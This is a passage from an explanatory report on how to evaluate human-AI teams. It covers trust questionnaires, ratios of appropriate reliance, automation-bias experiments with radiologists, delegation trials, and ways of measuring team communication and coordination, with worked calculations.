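Twelve questions are also too many to ask during a mission, so the same researchers produced a three-question version that gave similar results. Other researchers ask a single question in a pop-up that briefly pauses a simulation. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) points out that a single question can detect a change in trust soon after the event that caused it. However, respondents each apply their own definition of trust.

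Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. When researchers analysed which statements people answer alike, they found two related groups of statements, roughly corresponding to trust and distrust. The Army Research Laboratory (2024) also examined this question and re-analysed earlier data with separate trust and distrust scores. The National Academies committee wanted researchers to study distrust separately too. A nurse might be confident in an AI's grades and still worry about the harm a wrong grade could do. Averaging all the nurse's answers into one score would suggest moderate trust, whereas separate averages for trust and distrust would show both attitudes.

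Defence evaluators have a shorter questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), from the Institute for Defense Analyses. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) explains that researchers had previously inferred trust from whether people relied on a system and needed a validated way to measure it directly. Four of the nine items cover the user's understanding of the system, including its limitations, and five cover its performance, including its consistency. Respondents rate their agreement on a seven-point scale, and evaluators can average each group of items separately. In studies with military-affiliated and civilian participants, the answers fell into these two groups, and both scores predicted related attitudes.

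Keeping TOAST's performance and understanding scores separate can reveal a risk of over-trust. Someone who rates a system's performance at 6.5 but their own understanding at 2.5 depends on a system whose failures they may not foresee. However, the understanding score measures only what people think they know, so a user who is wrong about the system's limits can still score 7.

Neither questionnaire focuses on how trust varies between situations. A driver may trust an automated car on an empty motorway but not near roadworks. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* describes a scale built to measure this variation. In the paper's first study, people gave different ratings after a video in which the automation nearly failed than after videos without a failure. The ratings were also distinct from people's general trust in automation.

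These scores are also hard to use for judging calibration, because trust and accuracy are measured in different units. Nobody can say whether 5.5 out of 7 is the right amount of trust in an AI that is right 90% of the time. Evaluators can ask users how many of the next 100 cases they expect the AI to get right, and compare their answers with the number it gets right. They can also vary the system's performance and check whether trust rises and falls with it.

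### Trust in armed drones and robots

The US Army has tried to measure calibrated trust with soldiers in the field. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report data from 114 soldiers at six events, although their abstract on the conference website gives the number of soldiers as over 80. The events ranged from a table-top wargame to live firing, and most of the work concerned armed drones and four-legged robots.

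The researchers considered general questionnaires such as the Jian scale and TOAST too broad for weapons in battle, so they wrote their own with help from experienced soldiers at West Point, the US military academy. Respondents compared the machine with a "battle buddy" in actions such as staying concealed, giving covering fire and avoiding fire on friendly troops. The questions used five-point scales, true-or-false answers and free text.

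The researchers analysed the answers from three of the events and found four groups of questions. Three groups made sense. They covered whether the machine worked and followed the plan, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. They concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust" and partly blamed questions that were confusing or asked two things at once. The three events also involved only 67 soldiers, a small number for this kind of analysis.

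The live-fire event had a better design for studying calibration. Eighteen soldiers trained with a drone that dropped practice rounds, and the researchers divided them into three groups whose drones had different levels of success. If trust is well calibrated, soldiers with the less successful drones should trust them less. The exercise stopped when all three drones had broken. In a separate test with six soldiers, the four-legged robot malfunctioned, and only four of the soldiers could complete a round of practice. The soldiers filled in trust questionnaires before and after training and again after using the weapons. Mezzacappa and colleagues don't report how trust changed, because they were still analysing the data.

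They also fitted soldiers with audio recorders and body cameras and followed units through a month of training and mock battles. Such recordings can show a soldier hesitating before launching a drone, or checking its report with a scout, but someone still has to infer what the soldier was thinking.

### Observed reliance

Evaluators can measure reliance directly by recording how people use the AI. Ficke and colleagues describe a simulated military escort in which the operator could override an automated system that engaged enemies. The researchers took frequent overrides as a sign of too little trust and rare ones as a sign of too much, and the operators' actions correlated with their questionnaire answers. But an operator who rarely overrides a good system is relying on it appropriately, so evaluators need to know the system's error rate to interpret the number of overrides.

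Eye tracking and brain recordings can measure a person continuously without interrupting the task. Ficke and colleagues say that these methods can be expensive and intrusive, and that things other than trust also affect the measurements. Most of the gaze studies they reviewed linked gaze to performance rather than trust.

A common measure of reliance is how often a person's final answer agrees with the AI's advice. Splitting the cases by whether the AI was right, as in the team-accuracy formula, is more informative. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports that, in 2,760 decisions about mammograms, radiologists were correct 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. The AI's advice may not explain all of this difference, because some of the images may have been hard enough to mislead both the AI and an unaided radiologist.

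### The two ratios of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues separate the effect of advice from mere agreement by asking people for an answer, showing them the AI's advice and letting them revise. They count only cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ and one of them is right. These cases give two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person starts wrong and the AI is right
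- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps their own right answer ÷ all cases in which the person starts right and the AI is wrong

Suppose a nurse and an AI grade 100 photographs as diseased or healthy and disagree on 40 of them.

| | Nurse switches | Nurse keeps first answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse starts wrong, AI right (30 cases) | 21 | 9 | Relative AI reliance: 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70 |
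| Nurse starts right, AI wrong (10 cases) | 6 | 4 | Relative self-reliance: 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40 |

The nurse usually accepts a correction from the AI, but gives up a right answer more than half the time when the AI suggests a wrong one. A perfect result would be 1 for accepting corrections and 1 for keeping right answers. Someone who always followed the AI would score 1 and 0, and someone who always ignored it would score 0 and 1.

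Suppose that in the other 60 cases the nurse and the AI are both right 50 times and both wrong ten times, and that the nurse never changes an answer the AI agrees with. The nurse alone gets 60 right and the AI alone gets 80. Together they get 50 + 21 + 4 = 75 right, so the team achieves augmentation but not complementarity. With the same relative AI reliance, the nurse would have to keep the correct answer in nine of the ten cases where only the nurse was right at first for the team to match the AI, and in all ten for the team to beat it.

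A simpler count, of all 80 cases in which the AI was right, would make the nurse look better. The nurse's final answer was right in 71 of them, or 89%, but in 50 of those 71 the nurse had the right answer before seeing any advice.

Evaluators also need more cases to estimate these ratios than they might expect. In this example, relative self-reliance is based on only ten decisions. Even if those decisions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for 0.40 runs from about 0.12 to 0.74. A better AI makes fewer errors, so evaluators need more cases to observe enough of them. They can add cases that the AI gets wrong, but users may then become more suspicious of the AI than they would be at work.

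Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72. Highlighting the words behind the AI's advice raised relative AI reliance to 0.39, a statistically borderline increase, and left relative self-reliance almost unchanged at 0.69. Participants in both groups were right only about 55% of the time before seeing the advice. Many of their right answers must have been lucky guesses, so sticking with one didn't always mean that they had spotted the AI's error.

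People who reported more trust in the AI accepted more of its corrections (higher relative AI reliance) but also more of its mistakes (lower relative self-reliance). Both effects were small, but they show why evaluators shouldn't aim for more trust.

More recent work also suggests that explanations do little to help people reject bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

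### Asking for an answer before the advice

Both ratios require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, because evaluators can't otherwise tell whether the AI changed their minds. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first changes the task. Someone who has already studied the case is better prepared to question the AI, but may also be reluctant to abandon the answer they just gave. Earlier research suggests that answering first reduces over-reliance. This order may also explain why so few of Schemmer's participants switched to the AI's answer when it was right.

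A test in which staff record their own opinion before seeing the AI's advice matches the job if the clinic plans to work in that order. If the AI's result will already be on the screen when a radiologist opens an image, the same test may overstate how well the radiologist resists bad advice. With a conversational AI, the user's first answer can also change the advice, as it did in Everett and colleagues' trial.

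Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the unaided answer with a model built from the answers of people who worked without AI. Evaluators can also have the same people judge the same cases without AI in a separate session, long enough before or after to limit what they remember. Users then see the advice as they normally would, but people don't always give the same answer twice, so some apparent switches will be ordinary inconsistency. If evaluators do ask for an answer first, they can randomly assign some users to see the advice at once, then compare the groups' final accuracy to see how much asking first affects it.

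Most studies haven't used these alternatives. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty asked participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, and ten used relative AI reliance as a measure. Twenty recruited lay participants or online workers, often for tasks outside their expertise. The published figures are therefore a poor guide to how a surgeon or a pilot would respond to advice that is on the screen from the start.

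Raees and Papangelis add that the ratios suit tasks with a fixed right answer. A language model's treatment plan may be partly right, and a doctor may sensibly accept only part of it. To use the ratios, evaluators would have to divide the plan into separate recommendations and decide the right answer for each.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers can test for it by deliberately giving experts wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* with 27 radiologists who believed they were using a new AI product, although the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves.

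*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion with suggestions from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

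| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Every radiologist saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the figures don't show how many of those errors they would have made without one.

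Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists judge the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, first without AI and then three times with results that the researchers had made up and attributed to AI. These results marked four cancers as normal and eight healthy patients as abnormal.

Without AI, the radiologists missed the four cancers in 2.7% of readings. When the AI labelled these cases normal, they missed them in 20.7% to 33.0% of readings, depending on how the researchers presented the AI's result. For the eight healthy patients, the radiologists requested an unnecessary follow-up scan in 51.4% of readings without AI and in 80.5% to 86.0% with it.

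These figures give a rough estimate of relative self-reliance, assuming that readings that were wrong without AI would have stayed wrong with it. In the condition with the most errors, the radiologists kept about 69% of their correct answers when the AI missed a cancer, but only 29% when it raised a false alarm. Part of this difference may be sensible caution, because an unnecessary scan usually does less harm than a missed cancer. Evaluators should therefore calculate the ratio separately for each kind of error.

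The researchers analysed results from only five radiologists, so each figure for missed cancers comes from 20 readings. They excluded a sixth who suspected the study was about the radiologists' own behaviour.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that found a similar effect and a possible cause. Readers detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% of those the AI had failed to flag. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time looking at the cancers the AI had missed. They may have missed some cancers because they searched less carefully, not because they saw something suspicious and deferred to the AI.

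In a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each result, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Bernstein and colleagues' results complicate the advice about accountability. Their radiologists raised more false alarms when they believed the patient's file would include the AI's result (86.0%) than when they believed the hospital would delete it (80.5%). A doctor worried about having to justify disagreeing with the AI may find it safer to agree. A box around the suspicious area reduced missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%, even though the missed cancers had no box. The researchers think the box may have saved radiologists effort on flagged images, leaving more attention for the rest.

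All these experiments contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and Dratsch's supposed AI was wrong in 30% of the later cases. In practice, a good AI would mislead radiologists less often, but they would also have fewer chances to learn that it can be wrong. The experiments therefore can't show how often radiologists would catch a rare error.

### Willingness to delegate

Following an AI's advice differs from delegating to it, which means letting it act before seeing what it will do. A doctor might be glad to read an AI's suggestions but never let it prescribe. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of reliance in quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Teams had up to three people and two AIs.

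In one part of the game, an AI could answer for its team without permission, and a wrong answer could cost points. Players could mute an AI to stop it answering, but they still saw its suggestions in another part, where they discussed each question before giving a final answer. A team could therefore distrust an AI's judgement about when to answer and still use its knowledge.

Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving the AIs active. They achieved 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have allowed. Yet 73% of their decisions to mute came later than the best moment, and by then the AI might already have lost them points. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the method would work with newer models. Its main weakness is that players may mute an AI for other reasons. Strong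 players, for example, may prefer to answer for themselves.

In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used methods from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to test whether military medics are more willing to delegate to a decision-maker who shares their priorities. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the trials, which took place in Colchester and at Brize Norton.

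The researchers first used desktop scenarios and virtual reality to learn how each participant chose between casualties when there was no correct answer. The choices concerned whether to treat an attacker or a victim first, whether to favour someone from a similar military background, or the length and quality of life a patient could expect. An AI then imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or didn't. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

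Dstl announced the trial before finishing its analysis and did not report how often medics delegated or whether shared priorities made a difference. Hiding the AI's identity kept general attitudes to AI from influencing the answers, but it also means the trial can't show how willing medics are to delegate to a system they know is AI, which is the choice they would face in service. Adding a group who were told from the start would show how much knowing changes their willingness to delegate.

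Willingness to delegate also doesn't show that trust is well calibrated. A medic who favours casualties from their own side may readily delegate to an AI that does the same, and patients would be no better off. Evaluators can't calculate the reliance ratios for these scenarios because they had no right answer. They would first have to agree on acceptable priorities, or judge the AI on other cases where some decisions are clearly wrong.

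### Do trust ratings predict behaviour?

Critics argue that trust questionnaires reveal too little about what people will do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Their ratings explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice (the square of the correlation), and only 7% of the variation in how often they used the AI's explanations.

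These shares are far below the 70% that *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports for models that included trust scores, but that figure is for stated intentions. Participants rated their trust and then, a few questions later, said whether they would follow the system. People tend to keep such answers consistent, and they risk nothing by saying they would follow advice.

Raees and Papangelis also argue that even if trust ratings predicted perfectly how often people follow an AI, they wouldn't show whether people follow it in the right cases. Schemmer's results support this, since higher trust was linked to more good reliance and more bad reliance.

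Defenders can reply that trust is only one of several influences on behaviour, as the National Academies committee describes it, alongside others such as workload and self-confidence. An overworked nurse may accept an AI's grades without trusting them, and a confident surgeon may ignore an AI they trust. On this view, a correlation of 0.425 is respectable for a short questionnaire.

The reply justifies using trust ratings, but not as a pass mark. They are most useful for explaining behaviour that evaluators have already observed. If users often reject correct advice and report low trust, they may need better evidence of how the AI performs. If they reject it despite high trust, the evaluator should look for another cause, such as a confusing display or too little time to read the advice. Ratings also help when behaviour reveals little about trust, as when soldiers are ordered to use a system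 whatever they think of it.

### Trust between colleagues

In a multi-person team, an AI can also change how much people trust one another. Some of the Thai nurses hoped that the AI's results would persuade doctors to take the nurses' own readings seriously. People's trust in an AI depends partly on what colleagues say about it. The National Academies committee cites reputation and gossip as influences on trust, and notes that an AI can affect the trust of people who never operate it. But the model of trust the committee presents covers only two parties at a time.

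McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) propose a framework in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* for how trust develops as a team works with an AI over time. They note that trust between people reduces the need for monitoring and helps a team communicate. If an AI weakened that trust, colleagues might check each other's work more often, and an evaluator could count these checks. This remains a hypothesis; the framework and the committee's chapter set out what to study, but neither provides measurements of colleagues' trust in each other before and after an AI arrives.

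An evaluator could ask each person to rate their trust in every teammate separately. In a team of three people and one AI, each person would rate two colleagues and the AI, giving nine ratings, six of them between people. Ficke and colleagues note that using a single question for each rating makes such networks of ratings practical. The evaluator would repeat the ratings after the team had worked with the AI and compare the changes with those in similar teams without an AI. Otherwise, a rise in trust might only mean that the members had got to know each other.

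Observing the team's decisions can't replace these ratings. When one of Gor's quiz teams muted an AI, the researchers couldn't tell whether all three players distrusted the AI or one had persuaded the others.

Evaluators often want one trust score per team, and the obvious method is to average the members' ratings. That makes sense only if the members broadly agree. Organisational psychologists commonly check this by comparing the spread of the ratings with the spread that random answers would produce:

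Agreement = 1 − (variance of the members' ratings ÷ variance of random ratings)

To calculate agreement, researchers divide the variance of the ratings by the variance of random ratings and subtract the result from 1. On a seven-point scale, random ratings have a variance of 4. If three soldiers rate a drone 5, 5 and 6, their average is 5.3, the variance is 0.33 and agreement is 0.92. If three others rate it 3, 6 and 7, their average is also 5.3, but the variance is 4.33 and agreement is just below zero, which researchers treat as no agreement. A common rule of thumb is to average ratings only when agreement is at least 0.70.

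Ratings should also be more alike within teams than between them. If every soldier in a battalion rates the drone 5 or 6, agreement within each team will be high, but the team averages will be too similar to distinguish the teams well. Evaluators shouldn't average ratings of "I trust the drone", which is a personal belief, with ratings of "my team trusts the drone", which is a judgement about the group.

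When team members disagree, the evaluator should report their ratings by role. If the drone's operator is the soldier who gave it a 3, the drone may stay on the ground however much the other two trust it.

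## Measuring communication and coordination

Trust ratings record what team members think of the AI and of one another. To find out how a team works together, evaluators study what its members say and do, such as whether a navigator warns the pilot without being asked, or whether a nurse contradicts a doctor who has misread a monitor. An observer can rate the teamwork on a scale, a coder can label every utterance and action in a recording, or software can analyse a log of who messaged whom and when. Researchers developed all three methods for human teams and later applied them to teams that include an AI.

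### Observer rating scales

Hospitals borrowed rating scales from aviation, where instructors score pilots on non-technical skills such as cooperation, leadership and decision-making. The hospital scales include Anaesthetists' Non-Technical Skills (ANTS), Observational Teamwork Assessment for Surgery (OTAS) and the Team Emergency Assessment Measure (TEAM). ANTS scores an individual anaesthetist, whereas TEAM gives the whole team a single score.

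A scale lists behaviours that an observer can see, such as a leader telling people what to do. Raters practise on example recordings until their scores agree, then watch a team live or on video and score each behaviour. TEAM has 11 items, with two on leadership, seven on teamwork and two on task management. Raters score each item from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 44, and add an overall mark out of 10.

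A good scale can detect a small change in how people work together. In *Impact of named caps on anesthesia and intensive care team performance* (Garnier, Mattatia and colleagues, 2026), 112 French hospital staff treated simulated emergencies without AI, sometimes wearing caps that showed their names and jobs. Instructors gave the teams an average TEAM score of 37 out of 44 with the caps and 33 without them. Questionnaires asking members how united their team felt showed no significant difference. The researchers hadn't told the instructors what the study was about, but the instructors could see the caps.

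Ratings are quick, and an instructor can use them in the debriefing straight afterwards. However, a single score for "teamwork" combines many judgements, and two raters may give different scores, or the same score for different reasons.

### Coding each utterance or action

Coders divide the recording into single utterances or actions and label each one using a codebook, which defines each type of behaviour and gives examples. They also note who acted, who was addressed, and when the utterance or action began and ended. A second coder independently labels at least a sample, and the evaluator checks how well the two coders agree.

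The percentage of matching labels isn't enough, because coders who mostly use one common label will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders label 100 utterances as "request" or "other". Each finds 20 requests, and they agree on 90 utterances. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Researchers commonly describe values above 0.6 as substantial agreement.

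Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, both rated teamwork and coded behaviour in three-member crews flying a simulated drone. Two experimenters rated each crew's teamwork from 1 to 5 after every photograph, but their agreement was low (kappa = 0.36). When they tagged specific behaviours, such as a status update or a repeated request, kappa rose to 0.77. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the kappa for ratings gave partial credit for near misses, but that should have raised the ratings figure.

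Coders can agree closely on a label that captures nothing important, because agreement measures only how consistently they apply it. Agreement also depends on how freely the people being studied can talk. Butchibabu, Sparano-Huiban and colleagues (2016), in *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication*, reached a kappa of 0.89, but their participants chose messages from a menu, which are easier to code than speech in a noisy recording of a resuscitation.

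### Analysing message flow

Software can measure communication without human coders by using only the sender, recipient and time of each message. The National Academies committee noted that such measures, which don't interrupt the team and can be available almost immediately, were becoming more common. It also found that researchers analysed the flow of messages more than their content.

One technique, recurrence analysis, measures how often a team's communication repeats itself. Suppose the navigator writes to the pilot, the pilot to the photographer and the photographer to the navigator, then the sequence repeats. The six messages can be paired in 15 ways. In three of those pairs, both messages have the same sender and recipient, so the recurrence rate is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%. "Determinism" is the share of these matches that fall within repeated sequences. Here it is 100%, because all three matches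 belong to one repeated sequence. High determinism suggests a settled routine, which helps until something unexpected happens. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review, describes research in which teams with autonomous systems had trouble reorganising when they met new problems, and suggests that these teams may be more rigid than all-human teams.

Schecter and colleagues (2017, Journal of Organizational Behavior) modelled which message was likely to come next in 55 military teams without AI. People who thought their team coordinated well were more likely to reply to those who had contacted them, to contact their contacts' contacts, and to spread messages around instead of sending everything through one person.

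Cooke and colleagues also used a measure of timing designed for their drone task. For each target, the navigator sends information about it, the pilot and photographer negotiate a height and speed, and the photographer confirms that the picture is good. The score is:

Coordination score = time from information to confirmation ÷ time from negotiation to confirmation

If the information arrives at 0 seconds, negotiation starts at 60 and confirmation comes at 180, the score is 180 ÷ 120 = 1.5. If negotiation starts at 0 seconds, the information arrives at 60 and confirmation still comes at 180, the score is 120 ÷ 180 = 0.67. A score below 1 means that the pilot and photographer began negotiating before they had the information.

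The communication channel affects coordination scores. In an earlier experiment with 20 all-human crews, Cooke and colleagues had half talk over an intercom and half use text chat. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a chat message, and the chat crews had significantly lower coordination scores. Their overall performance wasn't significantly worse, and the researchers interpreted the lower scores as a sign that these crews coordinated differently, not poorly. An evaluator who compares people talking to each other with people typing to an AI could easily mistake an effect of text chat for an effect of the AI.

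A log of senders and times also doesn't show whether a message was a vital warning or chatter. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Quality Beats Quantity in Team Communications*, Shannon Marlow and colleagues at Rice University found that communicating a lot did not always help teams as much as communicating deliberately and well. Too many messages can overload people or bury important details. Evaluators could use a language model to label messages by content, but they would need to check its labels against a human coder's, just as they check one human coder against another.

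### Information volunteered and requested

The anticipation ratio uses a little of the content. It rests on the idea that members of a good team know what their colleagues need and supply it before anyone has to ask:

Anticipation ratio = information sent ÷ information requested

A crew that volunteers 60 pieces of information and makes 20 requests has a ratio of 3. Evaluators should count only unprompted information in the numerator, because otherwise every answered question would raise the score.

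Published ratios aren't always comparable. Butchibabu and colleagues divide all communications by requests, which would give this crew 80 ÷ 20 = 4. They write that a value above 1 means a team volunteers more than it requests, but with their formula this is true only when the value exceeds 2.

Their experiment supports the idea behind the ratio, at least for people. Thirteen teams of four searched virtual rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order, without being able to see where their teammates were. On the two harder types of task, the five fastest teams had higher anticipation ratios than the five slowest. When the order of colours was most complicated, the fastest teams also sent more messages about the blocks they needed next, such as "Room A2 contains a yellow block". This second result is weaker because its p-value of .039 doesn't meet the stricter threshold of .017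 that the researchers had set to allow for several comparisons.

The best-known use of this approach with an AI is the final experiment in Cooke and colleagues' drone project. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) also reports the main results. Thirty crews flew five 40-minute missions to photograph targets, communicating by text chat. Participants served as navigator and photographer in every crew. The pilot was an AI in ten crews, an inexperienced person in ten, and in the other ten an experimenter who followed a script for sharing and requesting information at the right moments.

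| Average per crew | AI pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

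Crews with the AI scored about as well as those with a novice (the difference between 293 and 249 wasn't statistically significant), but they photographed targets less efficiently and exchanged fewer status updates. An evaluator who looked only at the mission score would have concluded that the AI was as good a crew member as a novice.

According to the National Academies committee, the AI in the experiment communicated less proactively than human teammates, and the people working with it also became less proactive over time. If so, an AI that volunteers little information could make its human teammates share less too. The status updates fit this account, but Cooke and colleagues report them as crew totals, which don't show how much of the difference came from the people.

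The AI had trouble understanding free text, so the researchers gave participants a template for writing to it. The template may be a simpler explanation for some of the result, because people who have to follow one may send fewer messages whatever their teammate does. Technical faults also made the AI stop interacting altogether in four missions, and the researchers estimated the missing mission scores.

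The counts also show a problem with the anticipation ratio. Cooke and colleagues concluded that crews with the AI requested more information than they volunteered, but these crews asked very few questions. Dividing each group's average number of updates by its average number of questions in the last mission gives about 2.6 for crews with the AI, 2.6 for crews with a novice and 2.0 for crews with an expert, so the best crews had the lowest ratio. A team that shares little and asks for little can get the same score as one that communicates well, so evaluators should report both counts as well as the ratio.

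The expert's contribution was clearer when a new target or another obstacle appeared unexpectedly. Crews with the expert were far more likely to deal with it than the other crews. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* reports that teams with synthetic agents score lower on this kind of coordinated response, and attributes the gap to the agents' lack of anticipation. In the drone experiment, though, crews with the AI did not do significantly worse than crews with a novice.

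People may also communicate differently simply because they believe a teammate is a machine. Cooke and colleagues tested this with 20 crews that all had human pilots, but told half the crews that the pilot was synthetic. Those crews made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the other crews, but the overall difference could easily have been due to chance (p = .45). The crews told that the pilot was synthetic also rated the pilot as a better team member. Almost all of them later said they had suspected the pilot was human, although being asked may have given some of them the idea.

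*Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, by Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, measured communication between people separately from communication between a person and the AI, which the crew totals in the table don't do. The study used a similar drone task, with two participants and a researcher playing the AI. When conditions deteriorated, the participants volunteered more information to each other and trusted each other more, but both trust and volunteered information declined between the participants and the supposed AI. An average for the whole team could have hidden these opposite changes.

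The AI pilot was a cognitive model, a program that imitates human memory and attention, with about 2,400 hand-built rules. Current language models interpret ordinary messages far better, so a new trial probably wouldn't need the template. It would still have to test whether the AI sends the right person useful information before being asked.

### Finding out what follows what

Lag sequential analysis tests whether one behaviour follows another more often than expected by chance. Counts alone don't show the order in which behaviours occur. If a nurse consults the AI ten times and speaks up ten times, the nurse may be voicing doubts because of what the AI displayed, or the two behaviours may be unrelated.

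The evaluator lists every transition from one coded behaviour to the next. "Lag 1" means that only the next behaviour counts. Suppose a recording contains 200 transitions, of which 50 start with "consult the AI" and 40 end with "speak up".

| First behaviour | Next is "speak up" | Next is something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult the AI | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Anything else | 22 | 128 | 150 |
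| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

If the order were random, a fifth of all transitions would end in speaking up, including a fifth of the 50 that start with the AI. The expected number is therefore 50 × 40 ÷ 200 = 10. The evaluator then converts the difference between 18 and 10 into a z-value, which measures how unusual it would be if the order were random:

z = (observed − expected) ÷ √[expected × (1 − share starting with the AI) × (1 − share ending in speaking up)]

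z = (18 − 10) ÷ √(10 × 0.75 × 0.80) = 8 ÷ 2.45 ≈ 3.3

A positive value means the sequence is more common than expected, and a negative value means it is less common. Values above 1.96 or below −1.96 are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Here, people spoke up after 36% of consultations with the AI, compared with 15% of other behaviours.

A larger z can reflect more data rather than a stronger link. If every count in the table doubled, the percentages would stay the same but z would rise to 4.6. The calculation also treats transitions as independent, although those from one team tend to resemble each other. If evaluators pool data from several teams, one talkative team can produce much of the result.

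### Speaking up in intensive care

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Human-AI teaming: leveraging transactive memory and speaking up for enhanced team effectiveness* to study whether an AI changes how readily clinicians contradict each other. People often keep doubts to themselves because they fear embarrassment or conflict, and the researchers reasoned that objecting might be easier when the evidence comes from a machine.

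The participants were 180 doctors and nurses from a Swiss intensive-care unit, in 45 teams of four. Each team treated a mannequin with a heart attack, multiple injuries or septic shock. Two specialists scored the teams' diagnosis and treatment with a checklist, and the researchers split the teams at the median into 22 stronger and 23 weaker ones. A trained coder labelled behaviours in the videos, including consulting the AI, asking a colleague for information, proposing a new hypothesis about the diagnosis and speaking up. A second coder labelled 10% of the data, and the two coders' agreement (kappa) was 0.79 for speaking up and 0.91 for consulting the AI.

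The AI was an adaptive ventilator, which continuously adjusts a patient's breathing support, a task doctors and nurses used to do. The participants had used it for at least six months. It doesn't converse or suggest a diagnosis. "Consulting the AI" meant opening tabs on its screen and looking for patterns in the data, often while changing the ventilator's settings. A clinician might then tell a colleague that the breathing pattern didn't fit the suspected diagnosis.

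The stronger and weaker teams differed in the order of their behaviours. None of the five coded behaviours, including consulting the AI and speaking up, differed significantly in frequency. The table gives the z-values and p-values that Bienefeld and colleagues published, along with the two-sided p-values that match the z-values.

| Sequence | Teams | z | Published p | Correct p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
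| Consult AI → new hypothesis | Stronger | 3.01 | .004 | .003 |
| Consult AI → new hypothesis | Weaker | 1.55 | .012 | .12 |
| Consult AI → speak up | Stronger | 5.09 | .000 | below .001 |
| Consult AI → speak up | Weaker | 0.87 | .273 | .38 |
| Ask colleague → new hypothesis | Stronger | −2.68 | .007 | .007 |
| Ask colleague → new hypothesis | Weaker | −3.03 | .004 | .002 |
| Ask colleague → speak up | Stronger | −2.06 | .048 | .039 |
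| Ask colleague → speak up | Weaker | −1.92 | .063 | .055 |

Most of the published p-values are wrong. They match the height of the normal curve at each z-value, whereas a p-value is the area in the curve's tails. The .012 also appears to have a misplaced decimal point. That value would make the link between consulting the AI and forming a new hypothesis significant in weaker teams too, but its z-value of 1.55 is not significant. Bienefeld and colleagues also describe the last result in the table as significant, although its z-value of −1.92 falls just short of the threshold. The main finding, that people in stronger teams spoke up unusually often straight after consulting the AI, still holds after these corrections.

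A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't prove that the groups differ, and Bienefeld and colleagues didn't test the difference directly. A rough test, which assumes that both groups supplied similar amounts of data, is to subtract one z-value from the other and divide by the square root of 2. This gives 3.0 for speaking up and 1.0 for new hypotheses, so the difference between stronger and weaker teams is fairly convincing for speaking up but not for hypotheses. The 3.0 is probably too high, because events within a team aren't independent.

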